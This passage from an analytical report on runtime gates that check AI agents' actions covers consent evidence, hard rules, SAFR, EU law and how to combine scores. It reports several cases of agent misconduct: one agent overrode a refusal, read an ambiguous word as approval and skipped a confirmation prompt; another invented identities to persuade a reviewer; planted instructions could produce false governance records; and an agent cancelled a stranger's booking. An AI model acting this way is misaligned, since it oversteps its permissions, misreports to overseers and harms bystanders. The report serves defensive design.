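| Inference from the goal | The agent asks a supplier for a missing invoice so that it can pay | The manager may want the goal but not this way of reaching it |
| Silence | The agent announced a payment by email and nobody replied | She may not have read the email |
| Refusal | "Don't pay anyone whose bank details have changed" | She may have withdrawn it since |

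The order assumes that all the evidence comes from the same entitled person and is equally recent. A precise mandate from this morning is better evidence than a vague request from last month. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes mandates that are unlimited, restricted to certain actions or resources, dependent on conditions, or valid only when several people approve, such as two directors out of three. An unlimited mandate covers the most actions, but it is weak evidence that the person considered any particular one.

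Silence should carry almost no weight as evidence of consent. The GDPR's recitals rule out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent, and Farzulla distinguishes having no recorded objection from having a recorded agreement. A manager may not reply about a payment because she is on holiday or because she is content with it, so her silence barely changes the probability that she agreed. A refusal greatly lowers that probability and should stay in force until someone entitled to lift it clearly does so.

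### How ConLeash represents consent

*Options, Not Clicks* describes ConLeash, a detailed attempt to record what someone has agreed to in a form that a gate can check. ConLeash works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Under MCP's specification, applications are to get consent before a tool call, but the protocol provides no way to limit that consent to particular arguments or to revoke it. Many applications offer only "Allow Once" or "Always Allow" for a whole tool, so a user who lets an agent search a sales folder may also have let it search their entire home directory.

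ConLeash converts each call into a "boundary" with four parts: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing, deleting or running code. Locations can be as narrow as one file or as broad as the whole machine or the public internet. An earlier approval covers a new call only if it covers all four parts. Permission to read a folder covers reading one file in it, but not deleting or emailing that file. The sensitivity label stays with the data from step to step, so compressing a sensitive file doesn't remove the label.

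If a call falls outside every approved boundary, ConLeash asks the user and offers permissions of different breadth, such as for one file, its folder or the whole project. The user's answer becomes a rule for later calls. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, and no later approval overrides them. A language model translates the calls and prohibitions into formal terms, and a logic program decides whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If the most specific rules that apply conflict, ConLeash asks the user.

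The researchers tested ConLeash on ConsentBench, a set of 984 sessions with 3,538 tool calls. The sessions are based on 13 real MCP servers, such as Slack and Gmail. A language model wrote them, and the researchers checked them with code and by hand. The agent stays within the user's consent in 203 sessions, exceeds it in 640 and breaks a stated prohibition in 141.

| Type of session | One server: calls correct | One server: whole sessions correct | Several servers: calls correct | Several servers: whole sessions correct |
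|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within consent | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Exceeds consent | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 84.0% |
| Breaks a prohibition | 93.6% | 86.4% | 95.4% | 73.9% |
| All sessions | 98.7% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 82.6% |

ConLeash decided 98.2% of all calls correctly. It flagged all 1,440 calls that exceeded the user's consent and missed 15 of the 356 that broke a prohibition. Some of the misses came from rules that its formal language can't express, such as a ban on inviting outsiders to calendar events, which requires knowing which email addresses are external. Small error rates per call also add up, and ConLeash made at least one mistake in about a sixth of the sessions that used several servers.

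These results are good, but they mostly show that ConLeash applies its own definition of consent consistently. The correct answers came from simulating the consent process, and violations were sorted by the part of the boundary they crossed. The results don't show whether real users draw boundaries in the same places.

A second test used 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. The researchers marked 291 boundary crossings among 1,435 tool calls, again by their own definition. ConLeash detected 278 of them, or 95.5%. "Always Allow" detected none. Claude Code's auto mode, where a model judges each call's risk, detected six, though it was not designed to track what a user had agreed to. These figures do not measure how many needless prompts ConLeash would have caused. The advertised time of 8.2 milliseconds per call covers only the logic program. The language model's translation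 adds 4.69 seconds unless the system has prepared it in advance.

In the user study, each of the 16 participants did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts that each covered a whole tool. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. The higher rate is less worrying because ConLeash's "Always Allow" applied only within a boundary, and ConLeash asked again when the agent crossed it. Earlier consent covered 41.9% of calls, which went ahead without a prompt. Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions for three further tasks, and ConLeash enforced 45. The other three failed because their wording was too vague, such as "don't touch my photos".

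Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. Their median confidence in the scope of their permissions was 5 out of 5 with ConLeash and 3 with the ordinary prompts, and they also rated their consent as better informed with ConLeash. But the group was small, and people can feel well informed without knowing what they have permitted.

For the accounts agent, ConLeash's four parts omit the amount of a payment and whether the user is entitled to approve it. The system also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today". It would class payments (b) and (c) both as writes to an outside destination. A more specific rule naming the payee's account might separate them, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

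### An ambiguous word and a standing refusal

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports a case in which an agent took an ambiguous word as approval. It happened at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six AI agents in its daily work. The main agent recommended installing a software tool immediately. A second agent, responsible for oversight, objected, and the laboratory's principal investigator decided against the installation. The oversight agent then told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

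Six hours later, the investigator forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion and asked the main agent for any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The investigator replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began the installation in the same turn.

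The first attempt stopped at a confirmation prompt, so the agent ran the command again with an option that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 components and overwrote the registry of the agent's 17 existing skills. The agent then installed a package system-wide and tried to set up authentication and then to run a command with administrator rights, which the system blocked. The investigator noticed twelve minutes after the exchange began and told the agent to stop. The oversight agent found and removed the system-wide package the next day, but finding the rest of the damage took a fuller review days later.

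The investigator's "continué" should have counted for little, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there was a 5% chance that he had changed his mind since refusing the installation, and that he would say "continué" 90% of the time if he wanted it and 60% of the time if he only wanted to hear more. The probability that he had approved the installation is then (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6), or about 7%. Any word that a person would be likely to use in either case is also weak evidence of consent.

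The agent's phrase "with your approval" also adds an approval to the log that nobody clearly gave. A grader should count only evidence from the person entitled to approve the action and ignore the agent's account of what that person agreed to.

Cuadros and Maiga recommend storing a refusal as an enforced rule, because an agent may disregard a refusal sent as a message and follow whatever it reads next. They also recommend structured approval for irreversible operations and a new approval each time an agent moves to a higher level of access. These recommendations are sensible, but the case is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. The agent had unrestricted access to the command line, an instruction to "be resourceful before asking" and no rule about installing software. Cuadros built the system and took part in the incident, though the timeline is based mainly on system logs.

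### Consent that expires, ends early or changes hands

Consent can expire after a set time, and Haklidir's design stores a start and end time with each consent. South suggests limiting the number of operations instead, because a fast agent can do a lot of damage before a time limit runs out. An approval should also lapse when a fact it depended on changes, such as bank details, because this can happen before either limit is reached.

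Withdrawal is harder to handle when the agent is halfway through a task. Suppose the manager says "stop" after the agent has paid 15 of 40 invoices. She had consented to those 15 payments when the agent made them. Similarly, under the GDPR, withdrawing consent to the processing of personal data does not make earlier processing unlawful. The other 25 payments no longer have her consent, including any already queued. *Delegation Rights* therefore proposes that revocation should cancel the agent's credentials, stop pending actions and, where applicable, trigger the deletion of data.

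Some effects can't be reversed this way. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant. The agent gives the user's address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and it tries another. The first restaurant still has the address, whatever the user decides next. Any other agents involved may also carry on as if the user still consented.

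South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem for agents that pass their permissions on. Some digital credentials let an agent create a copy with narrower permissions for a helper without contacting the original issuer, so there is no immediate way to tell every holder of a copy that the user has withdrawn permission.

Withdrawal and refusal also need different treatment when an agent serves several people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA that cancels one line of delegation but keeps a shared agent available while another independent line is valid. If two managers have each told the agent to pay suppliers, and one withdraws her instruction because she is leaving, the agent can reasonably keep acting on the other's. If she withdraws it because she suspects fraud, the agent shouldn't keep paying suppliers on her colleague's instruction without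 telling him.

Consent also tends to lose detail as it passes between agents. Haklidir calls this "consent chain degradation" and describes a patient who agrees to a robot nurse's help with daily care. The robot nurse delegates medicine delivery to a pharmacy robot, which then delegates the task of giving the medicine to a bedside robot. Each step may seem reasonable, but the patient never agreed to take medicine from a robot, and the bedside robot has no record of what the patient said.

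Haklidir's proposed score for such cases is a weighted sum:

Γ = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × time since consent + 0.2 × length of the chain + 0.2 × vagueness of the consent

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, the weights come from a worked example, and the system must ask again if the score is above 0.45. For the bedside robot, three hours after the patient's consent, irreversibility adds 0.24, time 0.075, the length of the chain 0.12 and vagueness 0.06. The total is 0.495, so the system asks. If only one hour had passed, the time term would be 0.025 and the total 0.445. On the score alone, the robot could then give the medicine, although nothing about the patient's consent would have improved.

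The formula has no term for whether the action is within what the person agreed to. Haklidir's design checks this separately, requires fresh consent for irreversible actions whatever the score, and bars agents from passing consent on unless the person allowed it. These checks protect consent more than the weighted sum does. The framework is untested, and Haklidir notes that its weights and threshold need empirical work.

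Technical limits can stop a helper from gaining more power than the agent that appointed it. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a model may choose the credential's scope, so even a secure credential can grant permissions based on a misreading of the instructions. If three agents in a row each have an independent 95% chance of interpreting their instructions correctly, the chance that all three do is about 86%. Passing on the manager's original words with every subtask would let each agent, and the gate, check the action against what she said.

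### The 48,000-euro payment and the ledger

Payment (c) appears to fall within the manager's instruction, assuming the invoice is overdue. But she agreed to pay a supplier, and if the new account belongs to a fraudster, the agent would be paying someone else. The consent score therefore can't be higher than the probability that the account is genuine. If a grader thinks the account is 70% likely to be genuine, and is 90% sure the instruction covers an invoice this large, the score is about 0.63, provided the two doubts are independent. A phone call that confirmed the account would raise the score to about 0.9, even if the manager said nothing more.

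Asking the manager would also help, but only if the question mentions the new account. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a protocol called SUDP that ties a user's approval to a standard description of the operation. If the description includes the account number, nobody can reuse the approval for a different account. She may still overlook the number, so the request should state plainly that the bank details changed yesterday.

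The evidence for (d) is much weaker. Paying suppliers doesn't require sending an auditor the ledger, so the agent can't infer consent from the goal. An email from the auditor asking for the ledger isn't consent either, because an auditor can't agree to release it on the company's behalf. A contract that promises the auditor access would be a standing mandate, and the gate should check for one or escalate to the manager before the agent sends anything.

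The suppliers also have a stake in (d). Jenkins and colleagues raise the general problem of bystanders, who are affected by an agent's actions without having dealt with it. If the 200 suppliers together have as much at stake as the company, the manager's approval alone gives q = 0.5 under Farzulla's formula. If the company leaves the suppliers out of the count, q rises to 1, so the choice of whom to count determines the result before anyone looks at the evidence.

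Taken literally, the axiom would let any one supplier veto an audit, which is too strict for ordinary business. Data-protection law is more flexible. It covers the bank details of suppliers who are sole traders, but consent is only one of several legal grounds for sharing them, and a legal duty to have accounts audited can be another. Without another ground, the company needs the suppliers' own consent. The manager can't give it for them, so the gate should hold the ledger even if she approves.

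## Rules that a score may not override

A hard rule decides what the gate does with an action, whatever the score, while a soft rule only adds to the evidence, for example by raising the risk score or attaching a warning. The company requires a second person to verify new bank details. If this is a hard rule, the gate holds payment (c) until that person has checked the account, even if the grader is 99% sure that the manager agreed to the payment. If it is a soft rule, a high enough consent score could outweigh it.

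*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) uses nearly the same definitions. In this framework, breaking a hard rule leads to a block or escalation, so a hard rule doesn't have to forbid anything. Breaking a soft rule produces a risk signal, which the gate can weigh with the context. The paper gives nine example policies, and the table applies five of them to the accounts agent.

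| Policy | Example rule | Type | Effect on the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive searches | Escalate searches containing credential or financial keywords | Hard | Escalates almost every search for an invoice |
| Sensitive files | Block reads of credential files and system secrets | Hard | Little, since it has no reason to read them |
| Untrusted email recipients | Require approval for outside recipients who are not on a trusted list | Hard | Holds (d) unless the auditor is on the list |
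| High-value payments | Escalate payments above a threshold | Hard | Holds (c) but not (b), if the threshold is 10,000 euros |
| Out-of-scope file writes | Review writes outside approved folders | Soft, with a check by a language model | May flag a copy of the ledger on a shared drive |

Another of the nine, on destructive commands, is a hard rule but relies on a language model to validate the match. "Hard" therefore describes what happens once the gate decides that a rule applies, and a model can get that decision wrong. Cheng and colleagues have not yet validated the framework in production or compared it with alternatives.

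### Turning a written policy into a rule

A clerk can follow the policy "take care with suppliers who have recently changed their bank details". A gate can't, until somebody decides what counts as recent, where to find the date and what taking care involves. In the format that Cheng and colleagues propose, each rule has an identifier, the tool it covers, a type, a method of evaluation and a resulting action. The policy could become:

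```
id:         payee_changed_recently
tool:       make_payment
type:       hard
condition:  payee's bank details changed in the last 7 days,
            or the date of the last change is missing
evaluation: compare dates in the supplier record
action:     escalate to someone who neither changed the
            details nor asked for the payment
```

This holds payment (c), because the details changed yesterday, and leaves payment (b) to the gate's other checks. The date has to come from a record that the agent can't edit, and the gate has to check it just before the money leaves. Adding a new supplier's first account should count as a change.

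The seven-day condition is only a rough substitute for knowing whether anyone has verified the account, and a fraudster who waits eight days gets past it. A better condition would hold every payment until someone has verified the latest change, but the company would then need a reliable record of verifications.

Translating a policy into code can also change it without anyone noticing. The table by Cheng and colleagues blocks reads of credential files, but their sample code for sensitive files requires human approval. Either version could be sensible, but a company that used the code believing it banned such reads would be leaving the decision to whichever reviewer was on duty.

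*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends running each new rule in a flag-only mode first, where the gate logs what the rule would have done without acting on it. It also suggests templates that let a compliance officer choose the number of days without writing code. The company could estimate how many phone calls to expect by running the seven-day rule on last year's payments.

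### SAFR, a design for banks

*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) puts rules like this into a complete checkpoint for financial companies. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published the white paper on 3 July 2026 with eight companies, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. SAFR is separate from MAS's AI risk management guidelines, and Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and doesn't anticipate what future guidance will require. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* still advises companies to expect inspectors to ask about it, because earlier MAS frameworks began as voluntary documents and later shaped supervision.

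Before an action can take effect, the gate needs a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that work with this record:

- **Agent identity** matches the action to a registered agent before any other check.
- The **controls repository** is the institution's rulebook. Its rules can come from company policy, regulation, product terms or a user's mandate.
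- The **disposition engine** checks the action against the relevant rules and selects an outcome.
- The **audit log** keeps a record of every decision, which people can add to but can't alter unnoticed.

The possible outcomes are auto-execute, observe, escalate and deny. "Observe" releases the action but flags it for monitoring.

Bruno Boksic describes the engine in more detail in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (2026), a blog post for Treblle, which sells software for monitoring traffic between programs. Some controls are fixed checks, such as authorisation and exposure limits, while others are often probabilistic, such as the quality of the agent's evidence. Five factors calibrate the outcome: reversibility, financial materiality, severity of the impact on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. The first three are parts of materiality. Consent is not on the list and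 seems to enter through the users' mandates in the repository, so SAFR treats it mainly as a rule that an action must match. This works much better for a precise standing mandate than for an instruction such as "Clear the overdue supplier invoices", where the gate has to estimate what the manager meant.

The envelope's main weakness is that it contains the agent's own account of what it did. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that planted instructions could lead an agent to submit a false but consistent account. An envelope for payment (c) might record a phone call to the supplier that never took place. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's traffic. His employer sells such records, but the advice is sound. A gate should count the phone call only if the phone system or the caller confirms it.

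According to Fintech News Singapore, companies can install SAFR so that either the agent produces the record itself before each action or a gateway intercepts the agent's outgoing calls. The gateway is probably safer for hard rules, since Kaptein and colleagues argue that only a check the agent can't skip provides a guarantee. SAFR's case studies are not independent tests, because they come from companies that helped write it and from OCBC's subsidiary Bank of Singapore.

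### Rules about sequences

Some violations consist entirely of permitted steps. Accountants have long guarded against one kind with separation of duties, which stops any one person from controlling a payment from start to finish. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* warns that an agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments removes this protection.

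Suppose an accounts agent may draft payments and approve those under 500 euros. If the gate checks only whether the agent may approve 480 euros, the agent can approve a 480-euro payment that it drafted itself. The gate also has to compare the payment's approver with whoever drafted it.

That comparison is harder with agents than with clerks. If the accounts agent starts a helper and the helper approves the payment, the log contains two identities, but both act for the same principal, the person or organisation that gave them the task. The rule should therefore compare principals as well as the identities in the log.

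Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function of everything it may need to look at:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent and its registered details, P is the path of steps it has taken in the task, and s\* is the action it proposes. Σ holds facts shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them has read confidential data. The result is the probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control uses only A and the type of action, so it can't express separation of duties. Checking that rule requires P if the same agent drafts and approves a payment in one task, and Σ if a different agent approves it or if approval comes in a later task. The gate can usually use a short summary of the path, such as the number of steps and the most sensitive data the agent has read, instead of rereading all of it.

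The gate then combines the results of all the policies into one violation score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If any policy returns 1, v is 1 whatever the others return. An average would not guarantee this, because one certain violation among ten policies could average out to 0.1.

The formula is less reliable for uncertain policies because it treats them as independent. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a score of 0.40. If all ten were triggered by the same unfamiliar email address, the true probability may be close to 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of policies can block an action that none of them would block alone.

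The violation score leads to one of three outcomes. "Pass" lets the action through. "Steer" pauses the agent while the gate adds a hint to its context, requests a person's approval or alerts someone responsible. "Block" prevents the action, ends the task and reports the incident. Ending the task is drastic for an agent with 40 invoices to pay, since blocking one bad invoice would also stop the remaining payments.

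A threshold on v alone also can't separate actions to escalate from actions to block, because a policy returns 1 both when it forbids an action outright and when it requires approval that nobody has given yet. Cheng and colleagues' format avoids this problem because each rule specifies its own outcome.

Two of the sample policies in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* also need tightening:

- For high-risk agents, one policy requires a human approval somewhere in the path before any external action. Taken literally, the manager's approval of an email to a supplier would also let the agent send the ledger. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are tying each approval to one exact transaction, much as SUDP does.
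- Another policy scores any external message by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If the ledger has a sensitivity of 8 out of 10, every later email to an outsider scores 0.8, including one that merely asks for a missing invoice. Following the data itself, as ConLeash does, should cause fewer false alarms.

Shared facts can also be out of date. Suppose the company caps payments at 10,000 euros a day, and two agents each propose to pay 6,000 euros at the same time. If both checks read a running total of zero, the gate releases 12,000 euros. The reference implementation, by the company Kyvvu, updates its shared record with a delay, and Kaptein and colleagues accept that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. A payment gate should reserve each amount against the daily cap before it releases the payment.

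The paper presents no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are both affiliated with Kyvvu. Its argument that some rules can't be applied without knowing the path doesn't depend on experiments, but there is no evidence yet of how many violations such rules would catch or how many harmless actions they would block.

### Where fixed rules help and where they fail

A fixed rule gives the same result for the same facts, so a company can test it in advance and an auditor can rerun it later. Kaptein and colleagues require every policy to be deterministic for this reason, and they store the policy version in force with each decision. A language model used as a grader may give a different answer when it is given the same facts again.

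Fixed rules are also hard to get around by persuasion. SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, an opinion column, describes a safety test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. Persuasion of that kind would not alter the recorded date of a change to a supplier's bank details, but a false entry in the supplier record would, so a rule that uses this date is only as trustworthy as the record.

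A rule must also be enforced where the action takes effect. The same column describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and couldn't restore it. The gym surely didn't intend members to cancel each other's bookings, but nobody had built a rule against it into the server.

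The strongest objection to relying on rules is that someone has to anticipate each case. In Yang's tests, the list of forbidden text patterns missed most of the dangerous actions. A rule about money leaving the account, enforced where the company connects to its bank, leaves fewer gaps than a rule about a particular tool, which an agent that can write code may bypass. The company can also list the actions it permits and escalate everything else, but this requires more reviews.

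Rules don't account for context that their author left out. The seven-day rule holds a payment of 5 euros just as it holds one of 48,000, even if the supplier told the manager about the new account in person. An exception for payments under 100 euros would help, but it would also let a thief take the money in small amounts. Charltons Quantum compares a checkpoint like SAFR's to "four-eyes" approval, where a second person checks the first person's work, except that code does the checking at machine speed. The comparison is too generous, because a second person may notice something odd that no rule mentions.

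### When rules conflict

Suppose the company's rules require the agent to pay every invoice by its due date. Payment (c) is due today, but the seven-day rule requires the gate to hold it. The company can settle such conflicts in several ways, but none works well alone.

When rules conflict, **the strictest outcome applies**, so a block overrides an escalation and an escalation overrides a release. XACML, an established standard for writing access rules, includes one version of this rule under the name "deny overrides". It is a good default for a gate, but it doesn't account for the harm of not acting, such as a late fee.

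**The rule from the higher source takes precedence.** Law ranks above company policy, which ranks above a manager's instruction. This ranking settles many conflicts correctly, but it can't settle this one because both rules are company policy.

**The more specific rule takes precedence.** The rule about changed bank details covers fewer payments than the rule about due dates, so it applies and the gate holds (c). But a specific instruction to pay the landlord without review shouldn't override a general ban on paying companies under sanctions, so specificity should settle conflicts only between rules of equal rank.

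Letting the later of two conflicting rules win is normal for laws and contracts but risky for agents, because an attacker may have planted the latest instruction in an email. A later rule should win only if it comes from someone entitled to change the rules.

A sensible way to resolve conflicts between rules is to compare their sources first, then their specificity, and to take the strictest outcome if a conflict remains. The result for payment (c) also makes economic sense, because a late fee is small compared with a likely loss of about 38,000 euros.

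The company also needs a rule for when the gate fails. Kaptein and colleagues argue that blocking is the only acceptable default where regulation requires a guarantee. Blocking is reasonable for payments, which can usually wait an hour, but it would be a poor default for an agent that runs a hospital's ventilation, where stopping could do more harm than continuing.

### What EU law requires

Some hard rules come from the law, and a company can't lower their priority. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

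Kaptein and colleagues connect this duty to their "steer" outcome and say it starts in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

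Paying supplier invoices isn't on the Annex III list, so Article 14 would not normally apply to the accounts agent or its gate. It would apply to an agent that screens job applicants. Even then, the Act sets no threshold for a gate's score and doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Escalation can help a company comply, but the overseer must also be able to step in when the gate has released every action. Article 14 comes very close to setting a hard rule for a gate in one case, remote biometric identification. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

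Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the decision. Here too, a manager can't consent on that person's behalf.

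The EU Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's probability of repaying debts, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in people's protection whenever two companies split the work.

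Whether Article 22 covers a gate's score depends on whom the action affects and how much the decision relies on the score. If the supplier in (c) is a company, Article 22 doesn't apply, because it protects only natural persons. If the supplier is a sole trader and the gate automatically blocks her payment of 48,000 euros because of a fraud score, the effect on her could well be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. A short delay to a payment of 480 euros probably isn't significant enough.

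Releases can fall under Article 22 too. Suppose a bank's agent refuses a loan and the gate releases the refusal with a score of 0.97. The gate is also automated, so no person has taken part in the decision. A bank that can't rely on one of Article 22's exceptions therefore needs a hard rule that escalates every refusal to a person, however high the score.

Escalation takes the decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer actually makes it. Guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities require more than a token review, by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. If reviewers just follow the gate's score, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the score itself counts as the decision. That would extend the judgment somewhat, because it concerned a score that one company supplied to another, while a gate and its reviewer usually belong to the same company.

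## Combining materiality, consent and rules into one decision

After a gate has rated the harm, estimated consent and checked the rules, it has to choose one outcome. It can take a weighted sum of the results, multiply them, or use the worst one. It can also apply the rules first and use a score only for cases they don't decide. The same ratings can lead to a release under one method and a block under another.

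The table shows the invoice example scored with an equally weighted sum (an average), a product and a minimum. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. "Record" is the share of the agent's past actions that were correct and within the rules. "Harmlessness" is 1 if a wrong action would do no harm. The ratings are invented, and the 0.63 for payment (c) is the consent score from the earlier example. The gate in this example releases anything that scores at least 0.5.

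| Action | Consent | Record | Harmlessness | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Draft a reply | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| (b) Pay 480 euros | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| (c) Pay 48,000 euros | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| (d) Send the ledger | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

### How a sum hides grave harm

Averaging the scores releases payment (c), because the agent's good record and the manager's probable consent make up for the harm. This would happen however large the payment was, since the average would be 0.54 even with a harmlessness score of 0.

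A part with weight w can lower the total by at most w, so it can stop an otherwise perfect action only if the threshold is above 1 − w. With three equal weights, the threshold must be above 0.67. Giving harmlessness more than half the weight would also let it stop any action at a threshold of 0.5. But then every completely harmless action would pass, even one the manager had refused.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a blog post from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a score with this problem and a remedy for it. The score covers an agent's last 50 actions and runs from 0 to 100. Accuracy has a weight of 25%, safety, consistency and compliance have 20% each, and efficiency has 15%. The total places the agent in one of four tiers:

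- Probation (0 to 40): the agent can only read and list.
- Supervised (41 to 70): it can also write, and a person approves high-risk actions.
- Trusted (71 to 90): it can execute and modify, and the system flags anomalies for review.
- Autonomous (91 to 100): it has full access, and people only audit its actions afterwards.

An agent with a safety score of 0 and full marks for everything else would total 80, which is in the Trusted tier. Promotion to the Autonomous tier requires a total of 96, which an agent with full marks for everything else could reach with a safety score of 80. It could then stay in that tier until its safety score fell to about 55.

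AWS prevents this with a separate floor for the safety score, which it describes as "never averaged away". An agent whose safety score falls below the floor moves to a lower tier at once, whatever its total score. Operators' decisions also limit the safety score, so if they reject 30% of the agent's proposed actions, the score can't be above 70. When one agent delegates to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies. The post gives no value for the floor and no test results.

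The floor protects against an agent with a poor safety record, but an agent with an excellent record could still make payment (c). A good record makes a mistake less likely but does not reduce its size. AWS's design can deal with the payment only through its access rules, which check the details of each call. Under these rules, one prohibition overrides any number of permissions.

Strong consent can also outweigh harm even when the two scores are not added together. *Who Governs the Machine?* proposes that a high risk score should not automatically lead to escalation, because extra logging and a later review may be enough if the action also fits the authorised task well. This is sensible for reading a sensitive file, but a fraudulent payment that closely resembles the task would also go ahead, and the log would only help to explain the loss afterwards.

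### Products and minimums

Taking the product or minimum of the ratings holds payment (c), because good ratings elsewhere can't make up for a very bad one. But multiplying has this effect only when the parts are reasons to permit an action. When they are risks, one low value lowers the whole score and makes the gate more lenient. GuardianAgent works this way, multiplying likelihood, sensitivity and a transparency factor. If its likelihood estimate is 0.02, even the most sensitive data gets a low score unless the transparency factor is very large.

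Products also shrink as designers add parts. Five parts rated 0.9 give 0.59, and ten give 0.35, so a threshold that works for three parts will be too strict for ten. Taking the minimum avoids this but ignores every part except the worst, so an action rated 0.4 on every part gets the same score as one rated 0.4 on a single part and 1 on the rest. It also treats 0.4 for consent as equal to 0.4 for harmlessness, though nothing in the scales makes them comparable.

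Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, use the same idea with the signs reversed. In their design, from the network company Cisco, each tool has a risk score, and a language model works out which tools a task needs. The task's risk can be a weighted sum of those tools' scores or the highest one, which they call a conservative choice. In their example, an agent responding to a security incident needs to change a firewall (9.5 out of 10) and restore a database (7.0), so the task scores 9.5.

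Adding harmless tools to a plan can lower its average risk score without making its riskiest action any safer. In this example, the average of 9.5 and 7.0 is 8.25, which is above the threshold of 8.0. Adding three harmless tools rated 2.0 would lower the average to 4.5, although the agent would still be changing the firewall. The maximum would stay at 9.5, but it doesn't account for accumulated risk, so a task touching ten systems rated 7.5 would score only 7.5.

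The language model also estimates how uncertain it is about its own plan, from 0 to 1. The gate escalates if the risk is above 8.0 or the uncertainty is above 0.6. Because the limits are separate, a task with a risk of 7.9 and an uncertainty of 0.59 goes ahead automatically, while a nearly harmless task with an uncertainty of 0.61 goes to a person. It would make more sense to tolerate less uncertainty as the risk rises. The design also rates the risk of each tool rather than each call, so payments (b) and (c) would get the same risk. Fleming and colleagues give two worked examples but no experiment.

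Products and minimums can both hold harmless actions. If the consent score for the draft in (a) were 0.4, both methods would hold it, even though an unwanted draft would harm nobody. The amount of consent an action needs should depend on how much harm it could do.

### Checking the conditions before scoring

The fourth method uses rules to decide which actions the agent may take at all, and a score to decide among those. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends this order, and Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, worked it out for an agent that helps coordinate care at home. An action is feasible only if

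C × R × P × Q = 1, and the risk index is within the range allowed for that action.

C is 1 if consent covers the action and its purpose, and 0 otherwise. R is set the same way for the roles of the people involved, P for the type of action and any approval it needs, and Q for the quality of the data. If any condition fails, the product of the four values is 0. The planner then ranks only the feasible actions, those with a product of 1, by their benefit minus penalties for possible harm, extra work and uncertainty. Saving staff time can therefore affect which permitted action the agent takes, but it can't make up for missing consent.

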